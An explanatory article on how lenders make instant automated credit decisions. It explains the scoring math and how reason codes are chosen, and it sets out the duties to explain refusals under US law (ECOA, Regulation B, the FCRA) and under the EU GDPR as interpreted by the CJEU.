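# Real-time automated credit decisions and the duty to explain them

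## How a lender decides on credit in seconds

In an automated credit decision, software grants, refuses or prices a loan by applying a lender's rules and a statistical model to data about the applicant. Lenders have used such systems for decades, and many online lenders now answer within seconds, often before any employee has looked at the application. The law in the United States, the European Union and some other jurisdictions gives refused applicants some right to know why. A lender can easily explain a refusal when its model is a short table of points, but less easily when the model adds up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees.

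### From application to answer

Suppose someone applies by phone for a $5,000 personal loan. The lender gathers the application details, pulls data from a credit bureau (a company that keeps records of people's borrowing and repayment) and checks the applicant's identity and income, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide the US nonprofit wrote with a working group of large banks. Fraud models compare the application with patterns from known frauds. If the lender cannot verify income directly, another model may estimate it.

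The lender then applies its policy rules, some of which require it to refuse an applicant whatever the score. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that rejects everyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years. A score can't guarantee that result, because good marks on one factor can make up for bad marks on another. In an illustration from Naeem Siddiqi's handbook *Credit Risk Scorecards*, between 8% and 22% of previously bankrupt applicants would pass on score alone, depending on the cut-off.

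An applicant who clears the rules gets a risk score, which the lender compares with a cut-off. FinRegLab's guide describes a lender that approves applicants who score 700 or above, rejects those below 600 and looks further at anyone in between. The score also affects the terms of the credit. In the guide's examples, a mortgage borrower with a score of 760 might pay 6% interest and one with 660 might pay 6.7%, while a high scorer might get a $10,000 card limit and a low scorer $1,000. The lender then sends its decision. In the United States, a refusal is an "adverse action", and the lender must send a notice that gives the principal reasons or states the applicant's right to obtain them.

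Banks train their underwriting models in batches and keep each model fixed until developers release a new version, so two identical applications on the same day get the same score.

### What "fully automated" means

In many of these systems, people still set the rules and cut-offs, review applicants in the middle band, and sometimes override the score. Siddiqi describes a bank with a cut-off of 200 points where branch staff with a good reason may approve someone who scores between 180 and 200, but nobody below 180.

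Published definitions of "fully automated" differ. Upstart, a US lending marketplace, reported that 91% of its loans in the first half of 2026 were fully automated. A personal loan counts if the company required no human involvement from the first rate request to the final funding; for car loans and home-equity lines, only the steps up to approval must be automated. The percentage leaves out refusals and applicants who did not take up an offer, and only about 19% of rate inquiries became loans in that period. CFOtech Asia, citing TrustPaisa's parent company, Fingular, reported that the Indian lender now decides all applications in real time and has removed manual verification entirely, which means that software issues the refusals too.

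### Why lenders want speed

Some lenders have to decide at once, because a shopper who wants to pay in instalments at an online checkout will not wait a day for a loan officer. Klarna, which offers this kind of credit, states that it assesses every transaction in real time. Its network carried about 3 million transactions a day in the year to June 2025, too many for underwriters to review individually. In the second quarter of 2026, it had more than 120 million consumers and handled $36.6 billion of purchases (Klarna, 2026).

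Cost matters as much as volume, because an hour of an underwriter's pay can exceed the interest on a small loan. China's MYbank had built a business on automating such loans by 2019, when Fortune described a three-minute process with no human bankers and a risk system that analysed more than 3,000 variables. Its borrowers included nearly 16 million small companies. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) credits automated underwriting in general with lower costs, fewer defaults, more consistent treatment of similar borrowers and more competition for them.

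Fast decisions depend on standardised data that a lender can fetch quickly and cheaply, and not everyone has such data. A person with a thin file has a credit record too short or sparse for traditional scoring. According to FinRegLab's 2026 guide, about a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, including the 12.5% of adults whom the main scoring models could not score in 2020. The 2021 report, which used older government figures, put the unscorable share at about 20% overall, nearly 30% among Black and Hispanic people, and about 16% among white and Asian people. Lenders try to fill the gap with alternative data, which comes from outside traditional credit files. US lenders concentrate on financial records such as the money flowing in and out of a bank account, while some lenders in developing countries use non-financial data such as mobile phone use.

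When a system refuses credit automatically, no loan officer has formed a view of the case that the applicant could ask about. The lender therefore has to find the reasons in the system, either in the rule that applied or in how the score was calculated.

### Turning a default probability into a score

The calculation starts with the probability of default, the model's estimate of the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a set period. Each lender chooses what counts as failure. Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, counted a loan as bad if it went 60 or more days past due in its first 18 months or if the lender ever wrote it off. They counted a loan as good if it was at least 18 months old and had never been more than 30 days late. A loan whose worst delay was 45 days fits neither class. A lender that defined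 default differently would get different probabilities for the same borrowers.

Scorecards, which add up points for each characteristic of the applicant, work with odds. If the probability of default is *p*, the odds of repayment are (1 − *p*) / *p*. A 5% probability of default gives odds of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds, called the log-odds, is 2.94. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, anything that halves the odds subtracts the same 0.69 from the log-odds, whoever the applicant is. Logistic regression, which FinRegLab's *AI FAQS* names among the usual methods behind established underwriting models, estimates the log-odds as a sum with one term per input. A lender can therefore print the whole model as a table of points.

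To get familiar-looking numbers, the lender picks an anchor and a step. Siddiqi gives the general formula:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

Suppose a lender wants 600 points to mean odds of 30 to 1 and every additional 20 points to double the odds. The factor is 20 / ln 2, or 28.85. The offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, or about 501.9. The applicant with a 5% default probability scores 501.9 + 28.85 × 2.94, which rounds to 587, so a lender with a cut-off of 600 refuses the application.

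| Score | Odds of repayment | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% |
| 587 | 19 to 1 | 5.0% |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 0.8% |

The scale is a convention and has no effect on how well the model predicts. Sinay and colleagues set 650 points to mean odds of about 4.7 to 1, with every additional 30 points doubling the odds, so 600 points would mean odds of about 1.5 to 1. They used the same formula to scale the output of gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning model, which means nobody can tell from a three-digit score alone whether it came from a one-page table or many decision trees.

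The cut-off is also a business choice. In one of Siddiqi's examples, a lender approves 55% of applicants and about 5% of its loans go bad. With a new scorecard, it could set the cut-off at 207, keep the bad rate at about 5% and approve about 62% of applicants. Or it could set the cut-off at 213, keep approving 55% and reduce the bad rate to about 2.5%. An applicant with 210 points would be approved at the first cut-off and refused at the second, with the same record and estimated risk.

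### How well a score ranks people

Default rates rise and fall with the economy, so lenders use a score mainly to rank applicants by risk. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) names the Gini coefficient and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic as the two most popular measures of how well a scorecard does this. The Gini coefficient equals 2 × (AUC − 0.5), where AUC is the area under the ROC curve. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* describes the AUC as the probability that a defaulter has a lower score than a borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

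In an example with seven past borrowers, two defaulted, with scores of 570 and 640, and five repaid, with scores of 590, 610, 630, 650 and 670. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives ten pairs, and the model orders a pair correctly if the defaulter has the lower score. The defaulter with 570 points scores below all five repayers, and the one with 640 scores below two of them. Seven of the ten pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUC is 0.7 and the Gini coefficient is 0.4. Siddiqi considers an AUC of 0.7 or more adequate in most cases where the data are good.

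The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the widest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who score that low or lower. Half of the defaulters and none of the repayers score 570 or lower, a gap of 0.5. All of the defaulters and three fifths of the repayers score 640 or lower, a gap of 0.4. No other score gives a gap wider than 0.5, so the statistic is 0.5. Lenders often sort accounts by score into ten equal groups and look for the widest gap among those. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the range that credit modellers usually accept. A value below 0.2 may indicate a poor model, and one above 0.8 may indicate a model that fits its training data too closely.

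Siddiqi objects that the statistic describes a single point, which may be far from the cut-off. In the example, the gap at 600 points is only 0.3. A cut-off there would refuse the borrower with 590 points, who repaid, and accept the one with 640, who did not. Both mistakes are possible even with an adequate AUC.

Lenders normally see repayment only from people they lent to. For everyone else, they have to infer what would have happened. Siddiqi's rule of thumb is that refused applicants would go bad at two to four times the rate of accepted ones. Lenders have therefore checked their predictions least on the people who receive reasons for a refusal.

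### Reading reasons off the points

A scorecard's table already shows the reasons for a low score. Here is a constructed scorecard on the scale used above, filled in for the applicant with 587 points. Neutral points are the points a characteristic gets when its value neither raises nor lowers the odds.

| Characteristic | Applicant | Points | Neutral points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past year | 2 | 104 | 124 | −20 |
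| Share of card limits in use | 85% | 109 | 124 | −15 |
| Credit inquiries in the past 6 months | 4 | 116 | 124 | −8 |
| Age of oldest account | 9 years | 130 | 124 | +6 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 22% | 128 | 124 | +4 |
| Total | | 587 | 620 | −33 |

The lender ranks the point losses and maps each to a reason code, a standard phrase for the notice: "recent delinquencies", "high use of available credit", "too many recent inquiries". The lender needs no separate method of explanation, because the points lost are part of the score calculation itself. Anyone with the table can check how each loss affected the decision, but an applicant who sees only the three reason codes cannot. Without the late payments, the applicant would have scored 607 and received the loan. Neutral points for card use would have raised the score to 602, also enough for approval. Neutral points for inquiries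 would have raised it only to 595, and the lender would still have refused the loan.

The list also depends on the benchmark. Siddiqi's main method compares the applicant's points on each characteristic with the neutral score, but some lenders use the average that applicants earn on it. In the handbook's example of time at the current address, a person who moved in 7 to 18 months ago gets 25 points, while the average is 27 and the best band gets 40. This person is 2 points below the average, a gap that would rarely put the characteristic on the notice, but 15 points below the best band. The points show what the scorecard counted, which may differ from what makes people default. FinRegLab notes that developers often pick one or two of several overlapping variables without knowing exactly what risk each one captures.

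A scorecard is easier to explain than other models because it assigns the same points for a late payment to everyone in the same band. A machine-learning model may give a late payment much less weight on a rarely used card than on one in constant use, so there is no fixed number of points for a late payment.

### What the reasons are for

FinRegLab finds three purposes in the legislative history and policy debates behind the US notices, one of which is to deter discrimination. A lender that must give reasons needs ones it can disclose, and regulators and advocates can look for patterns in them. In Siddiqi's worked example, the top three reasons for declining the applicant are recent inquiries, postal code and card use. A postal code can stand in for race or income, so listing it in a notice gives people reason to ask whether it does.

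Another purpose of explaining a decision is to expose errors. An applicant who is told they defaulted on a student loan, but has never had one, knows the file is wrong and can dispute it. The last purpose is to show people what to improve before they apply again.

These purposes can require different wording. "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" helps someone who has never missed a mortgage payment to spot a mistake. But it might lead another applicant to keep up with the mortgage and fall behind on a credit card, even though a serious delinquency on the card would hurt their score about as much. Some lenders therefore prefer a broader phrase such as "recent delinquencies on credit accounts". Some true reasons are also ones the applicant can do nothing about. For example, a past bankruptcy stays on a credit report for years, but the lender must still disclose it if it was a principal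 reason for the refusal.

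## What US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants

Two federal statutes determine what a US lender must tell people it turns down. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to ban discrimination in lending, and amended it in 1976 to entitle refused applicants to reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 gives them further rights when the lender relied on outside information about them. Neither statute exempts decisions made by software.

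Regulation B (12 CFR part 1002) sets out the detailed ECOA rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over responsibility for writing it from the Federal Reserve in July 2011, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). The regulation covers both personal and commercial credit (BankersOnline, *Part 1002*), and it applies to online lenders that are not banks.

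### When a lender owes a notice

Section 1002.2(c) of the regulation defines adverse action mainly as a refusal to lend substantially the amount, or on substantially the terms, that the applicant requested. There is no adverse action if the lender makes a counteroffer and the applicant accepts it, so someone who asks for $5,000 and is offered $3,000 has a right to reasons unless they accept the offer. Refusing a requested increase in a credit limit also counts as adverse action. So does closing an account or worsening its terms, unless the lender does the same to substantially all accounts of that class or is responding to inactivity or missed payments on that account.

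Online lenders often let people check a rate before they apply, and a refusal at that stage can also trigger the duty. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rules, makes this depend on how the lender responds. The lender may treat the request as an inquiry if it describes the loans a person could qualify for and how to apply. If it evaluates the person's information and replies that it would not approve a loan, it has refused an application and owes a notice.

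The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. An application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers. For an instant lender, that may be seconds after the applicant submits it. If something is missing but the lender has enough data to decide, it cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason for a refusal. For businesses with revenues above $1 million, the lender need only give notice within a reasonable time and provide written reasons if asked.

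If the notice mentions only the right to reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them and the lender then has 30 days to answer. Because the lender also has 30 days to send the notice, an applicant refused by software in three seconds could legally wait about two months for the reasons, even if they ask as soon as the notice arrives.

### What counts as a reason

Under section 1002.9(b)(2), the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender cannot meet this requirement just by citing its internal standards or policies, or by telling applicants that they missed the qualifying score.

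The official comments explain how this applies to scoring systems, and a lender that follows them in good faith has a defence if someone sues. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, so a lender whose model doesn't use time in a job can't cite "length of employment". The lender also can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. For example, the CFPB says a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how a car's age relates to repayment. The same applies to a postal code that the lender would prefer not to disclose. The rules don't fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

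The comments are much less demanding about detail. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that the period was too short, but "number of credit accounts" would be harder to interpret because it might mean too many or too few.

When a decision involves several steps, the reasons must come from the step the applicant failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the lender gives factors that were scored. If the applicant passed the score but an employee refused the application, the lender gives factors the employee reviewed. If the score fell in the middle band and an employee refused the application after further review, the reasons must come from both sets of factors. If a policy rule led to an automatic refusal, for example because of a past bankruptcy,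 the lender must disclose that specific factor.

### Two ways to pick the principal reasons

The comments describe two compliant methods for choosing reasons from a score, but do not require any particular method. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors where the applicant fell furthest below it. One uses the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Here are both methods applied to the hypothetical applicant from the previous section, who scored 587 against a cut-off of 600. The averages are also hypothetical.

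| Characteristic | Applicant | Average, just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 104 | 107 | −3 | 123 | −19 |
| Card limits in use | 109 | 120 | −11 | 122 | −13 |
| Credit inquiries | 116 | 121 | −5 | 122 | −6 |
| Age of oldest account | 130 | 126 | +4 | 127 | +3 |
| Debt payments and income | 128 | 127 | +1 | 127 | +1 |
| Total | 587 | 601 | −14 | 621 | −34 |

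Late payments rank first in the second comparison but only third in the first, because people who barely passed tended to have them too. A lender that lists two reasons would therefore omit late payments under the first method and put them at the top under the second, even though the person and the score are the same. Both lists comply. The ban on omitting a principal reason is looser than it sounds, because the choice of method partly determines which reasons are principal.

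The CFPB accepts any method that gives results "substantially similar" to either of its two example methods, but it doesn't define the phrase. Both examples depend on each factor having its own points, so lenders whose machine-learning models don't assign points have had to find substitutes for them.

Regulation B includes sample notices with checklists of common reasons for refusal. Lenders may use these checklists, but only for reasons that apply. According to the instructions for the forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, a lender that used a factor that isn't listed does not comply by ticking the closest match. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

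### What changes with the source of the data

A lender owes ECOA reasons wherever it got its data. The FCRA duties depend on the source.

| Source of the data | What the FCRA adds |
|---|---|
| A consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau | The agency's name and contact details; a statement that it did not make the decision; the right to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors; any credit score the lender used, with its key factors |
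| Another outside party, such as a landlord who answers the lender directly | The right to ask, within 60 days, what kind of information the lender used |
| The applicant, or the lender's own records | Nothing |

Lenders can get rent payment records, a common kind of alternative data, from a company that compiles rental histories, from the applicant or from the landlord. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. If the lender bought a report from a company, it must name the company, and the applicant can get the file and correct it. If the applicant uploaded the receipts, the FCRA adds no disclosure requirement, but the applicant knows what the lender saw. Information that came directly from the landlord is the hardest to check, because the lender has to disclose only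 the nature of the information, and only if the applicant asks.

When a lender uses a credit score from a bureau, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the bureau's score, while the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision, which may also depend on income or the lender's own model. The CFPB therefore does not accept the key factors as a substitute for ECOA reasons. If the lender refused because of delinquent debts on a credit report, it must give those debts as the reason, not just disclose that the report played a part.

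Applicants can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for their losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But most federal courts have held that only government agencies can enforce the notice duties in the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

### One refusal, two notices

Suppose the applicant with 587 points had applied for a $5,000 loan, and the lender had also used a bureau score in its review. This constructed notice would be unlawful:

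> Thank you for your application. We cannot offer you a loan at this time because you did not reach the minimum score under our lending policy. We used information from your credit report to make this decision.

It gives a missed score and an internal policy as the reason, and Regulation B rules out both. The last sentence fails to name the bureau or explain the applicant's rights, and it omits the bureau score. This version would be adequate:

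> We have declined your application for a $5,000 personal loan. Our principal reasons were recent late payments, high use of your available card credit and the number of recent credit inquiries. We relied in part on a report from Example Bureau (address and toll-free number). The bureau did not make this decision and cannot give you the reasons for it. You can get a free copy of your report if you ask the bureau within 60 days, and you can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it. We also used your credit score from Example Bureau, which was 648 on 2 November 2026, on a scale from 300 to 850. The key factors that lowered it were a recent missed payment, high card balances, few instalment loans and recent inquiries.

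The full letter would also need the lender's name and address and a standard paragraph on the ban on discrimination, naming the federal agency that enforces it for this lender. It would not need to include the cut-off of 600, the 13-point shortfall, or the fact that the loan would have been approved without the late payments.

### The circulars on complex models

Those rules date from a time when lenders could read reasons off a table of points. In May 2022, the CFPB took the position in Circular 2022-03 that ECOA does not permit a lender to use a complex algorithm if the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. The CFPB noted in a footnote that post hoc explanation methods, which are separate methods used to explain a model's output after the model has been built, only approximate the model. It said lenders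 must therefore be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with some models.

The CFPB's Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, covered the sample checklists and unusual data. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, the CFPB thought "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason. The lender might have to give details such as the type of business or the kind of goods. This is more than the official comments require, at least on their face, since they allow a lender to name a factor without giving further detail.

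The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not create an exception for complex models, because the regulation that the circulars interpreted still requires lenders to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored. A court could reach the CFPB's 2022 conclusion from that text alone. The regulation leaves open how closely a post hoc explanation must match the model and how much detail a lender owes about behavioural data, and lenders and applicants no longer have an official position on either question.

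### The rule of April 2026

A year later the CFPB changed the regulation itself. It published a final rule on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The best-known change removed the "effects test" for what lawyers call disparate impact. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group without enough business justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists two other changes: a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, and new limits on special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for groups with poor access to credit.

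The CFPB (2026) does not list the notice duty in its summary of the rule. ECOA, section 1002.9, the official comments and the FCRA still bind a lender that refuses an applicant today, whatever kind of model it uses.

The rule does change what an applicant can do with the reasons. Before July, someone refused partly because of a postal code could have argued under Regulation B that the factor shut out one racial group without good cause. Now an applicant has a claim under the regulation only if the lender treated people differently on purpose, for instance by choosing the postal code as a stand-in for race. The notices were meant partly to help expose discrimination, but an applicant can learn little about a lender's intent from a list of factors. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that the Federal Reserve had warned that rent and employment records could also act as proxies for unfair lending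 practices.

The CFPB bases its legal argument on the statute's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the agency concluded that these words do not refer to an action's effects. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) traces the effects test to 1977 and argues that the rule severely weakens the agency's fair-lending enforcement. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and the CFPB adopted it unchanged.

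*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says it is unclear whether judges will agree with the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a court could still decide that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The litigation mentioned in KPMG's alert concerns a separate rule on small-business lending data. Applicants refused home loans can also bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court interpreted in 2015 as allowing them.

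### What bank examiners look for

Banks also have to satisfy examiners, who review how they build and use models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk. They defined it as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. They told banks to document their models, validate them and have independent experts challenge them. The guidance didn't cover notices to applicants, but a bank is unlikely to explain a model accurately to applicants if it can't explain it to its own validators.

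The agencies replaced that text on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation and expert challenge but defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A false reason in a notice mainly harms the applicant, so a bank might count it as model risk only if it expected the mistake to cost it money. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law.

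The revised guidance applies to machine-learning models such as gradient-boosted trees. The agencies suggest that, for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind it. The guidance excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis, so it doesn't cover an automatic refusal for bankruptcy, even though the bank must disclose it to the applicant. Banks that buy a model may not receive its code or data from the vendor, but the agencies still expect them to understand its design and monitor its results. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance.

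The April guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, complained that bankers were left to sort out such systems themselves. On 4 November the OCC addressed them in a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the current administration's term for AI in general. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, but the OCC (2026) considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems. An examiner reviewing a scorecard or a set of boosted trees would still start from the April guidance.

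In its framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, the OCC advises examiners to focus more on what could go wrong and how much a system does without people than on its technical sophistication. By that standard, a simple system that refuses loans by itself could deserve more scrutiny than an advanced one that drafts internal memos. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no enforceable standards and that banks need not use it to assess themselves. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's position is that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, though its complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain.

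Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected later that month. The group argued that the framework does not address the risk that AI models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that it lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). In a separate report, Better Markets called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

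Federal law already guarantees most refused applicants a statement of reasons or the right to ask for one. That last demand therefore adds something only if it means a fuller or better-checked explanation. The criticism of the framework is stronger when applied to supervision, because the framework does not require a bank to show that its stated reasons match the model, which an examiner, unlike an applicant, could test.

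Better Markets also called the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. This criticism has some basis, because the OCC does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but the governance section, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, suggests that boards may establish one. The same section also suggests that boards and senior managers name accountable executives, which weakens Better Markets' complaint that the OCC neglects the responsibility of boards.

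### What states add

ECOA lets states protect applicants more strongly than federal law does, but the FCRA overrides state rules on the subjects that its adverse action notices cover. A state that wants to require more explanation may therefore face a dispute over whether it is regulating discrimination or credit reports.

As enacted, Colorado's 2024 AI statute covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including loan decisions. A lender that refused an applicant would have to give the principal reasons and explain how, and how much, the system contributed. It would also have to disclose the type and source of the data, let the applicant correct errors, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Of these, Regulation B requires only the principal reasons.

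The Colorado act treated banks as compliant if their regulators examined them under AI rules at least as strict as its own. The 2026 federal guidance would be a weak basis for that exemption because the agencies say it sets no enforceable requirements. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026, and pressure to rewrite it continued. The act's original wording shows how far a state might go, but it is not a safe guide to what Colorado lenders must do today. In a December 2025 order, the president criticised the Colorado law and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Such an order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

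State discrimination law can also allow disparate-impact claims, which the CFPB removed from Regulation B. In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed rules on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination, which covers lenders. Earlier that year, Massachusetts's attorney general used state law against a lender over the effects of its underwriting model. In such states, a refused applicant who finds a postal code among the reasons may still be able to challenge its effect without proving that the lender intended to discriminate.

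## What the European Union and other jurisdictions require

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. In the European Union, an applicant's rights depend more on how the lender used personal data and how much of the decision it left to software. The most important laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act of 2024. EU lawmakers postponed parts of the AI Act in July 2026 and were still negotiating changes to the GDPR that autumn.

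### Refusals by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although the article uses the word "right", the Court of Justice of the European Union treats it as a ban that applies whether or not an applicant objects.

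The ban has three exceptions. A lender may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The software may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

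Instant lenders will usually rely on consent or on the contract exception, and what counts as "necessary" under that exception is debatable. Klarna could argue that nobody can review 3 million transactions a day by hand. A bank that takes a week to approve a car loan would find it harder to show that it needs to refuse applicants automatically.

Under Article 15, someone subject to such a decision can ask the lender for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The lender normally has a month to answer. Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide the same kind of information in advance, usually in a privacy notice. Unlike US law, these articles do not require a lender to send reasons with every refusal, so an applicant who never asks may learn very little.

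The GDPR defines neither "decision" nor "meaningful". The CJEU has interpreted both words in disputes over credit scores.

### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose the factors or their weights. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

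In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender relies heavily on the score. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. No one disputed that scoring by SCHUFA, the German credit agency, was automated profiling. The score significantly affected applicants because, according to the Wiesbaden court that referred the case, banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low.

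The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would owe applicants no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give them the information they were entitled to because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

As a result, an agency whose scores play this role needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the law regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The law does require the data behind a score to be demonstrably relevant to the prediction, and a score can't rest on address data alone.

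The ruling makes an agency's duties depend on how lenders use its scores. The applicant from the earlier sections scored 587 on the lender's model and 648 at the bureau. If the lender refused almost everyone with a bureau score below 650, the bureau's score would be a decision under Article 22. If many people with 648 got loans, the decision would be the lender's own automatic refusal. The court set no percentage for "draws strongly", so national courts will have to judge the cases in between. A score still falls under Article 22 if an employee simply signs the refusals based on it, so how often staff depart from a score matters legally.

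### What an explanation must contain

The other case concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused to enter into or extend the contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done its duty, and CK went back to court.

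The new court appointed an expert, who thought that CK should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answer. The court had reason to be suspicious, because the information the agency gave CK showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

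Legal scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled the question in favour of applicants by finding a "genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, so that the person can understand which data it used. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

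The CJEU added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it, and its judgment is binding. The CFPB took much the same position on US law in the 2022 circular that it later withdrew.

The court also suggested a form that might be adequate: telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, think that this is the kind of explanation the court had in mind, because it helps a person to learn what to change. Here is a constructed version for the applicant with 587 points:

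> Our software refused your application because you scored 587 points and we require 600. It used your record of late payments, the share of your card limits in use, your recent credit inquiries, the age of your oldest account, and your debt payments compared with your income. Two late payments in the past year lowered your score the most. Without them, you would have scored 607 and we would have approved the loan. You can ask an employee to review the decision, and you can send us anything you think we should consider.

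This tells the applicant more than the adequate US notice in the previous section. The CJEU did not say that every lender must disclose a cut-off, but a lender would find it hard to tell applicants what would have changed the result without giving them some idea of how close they were to it.

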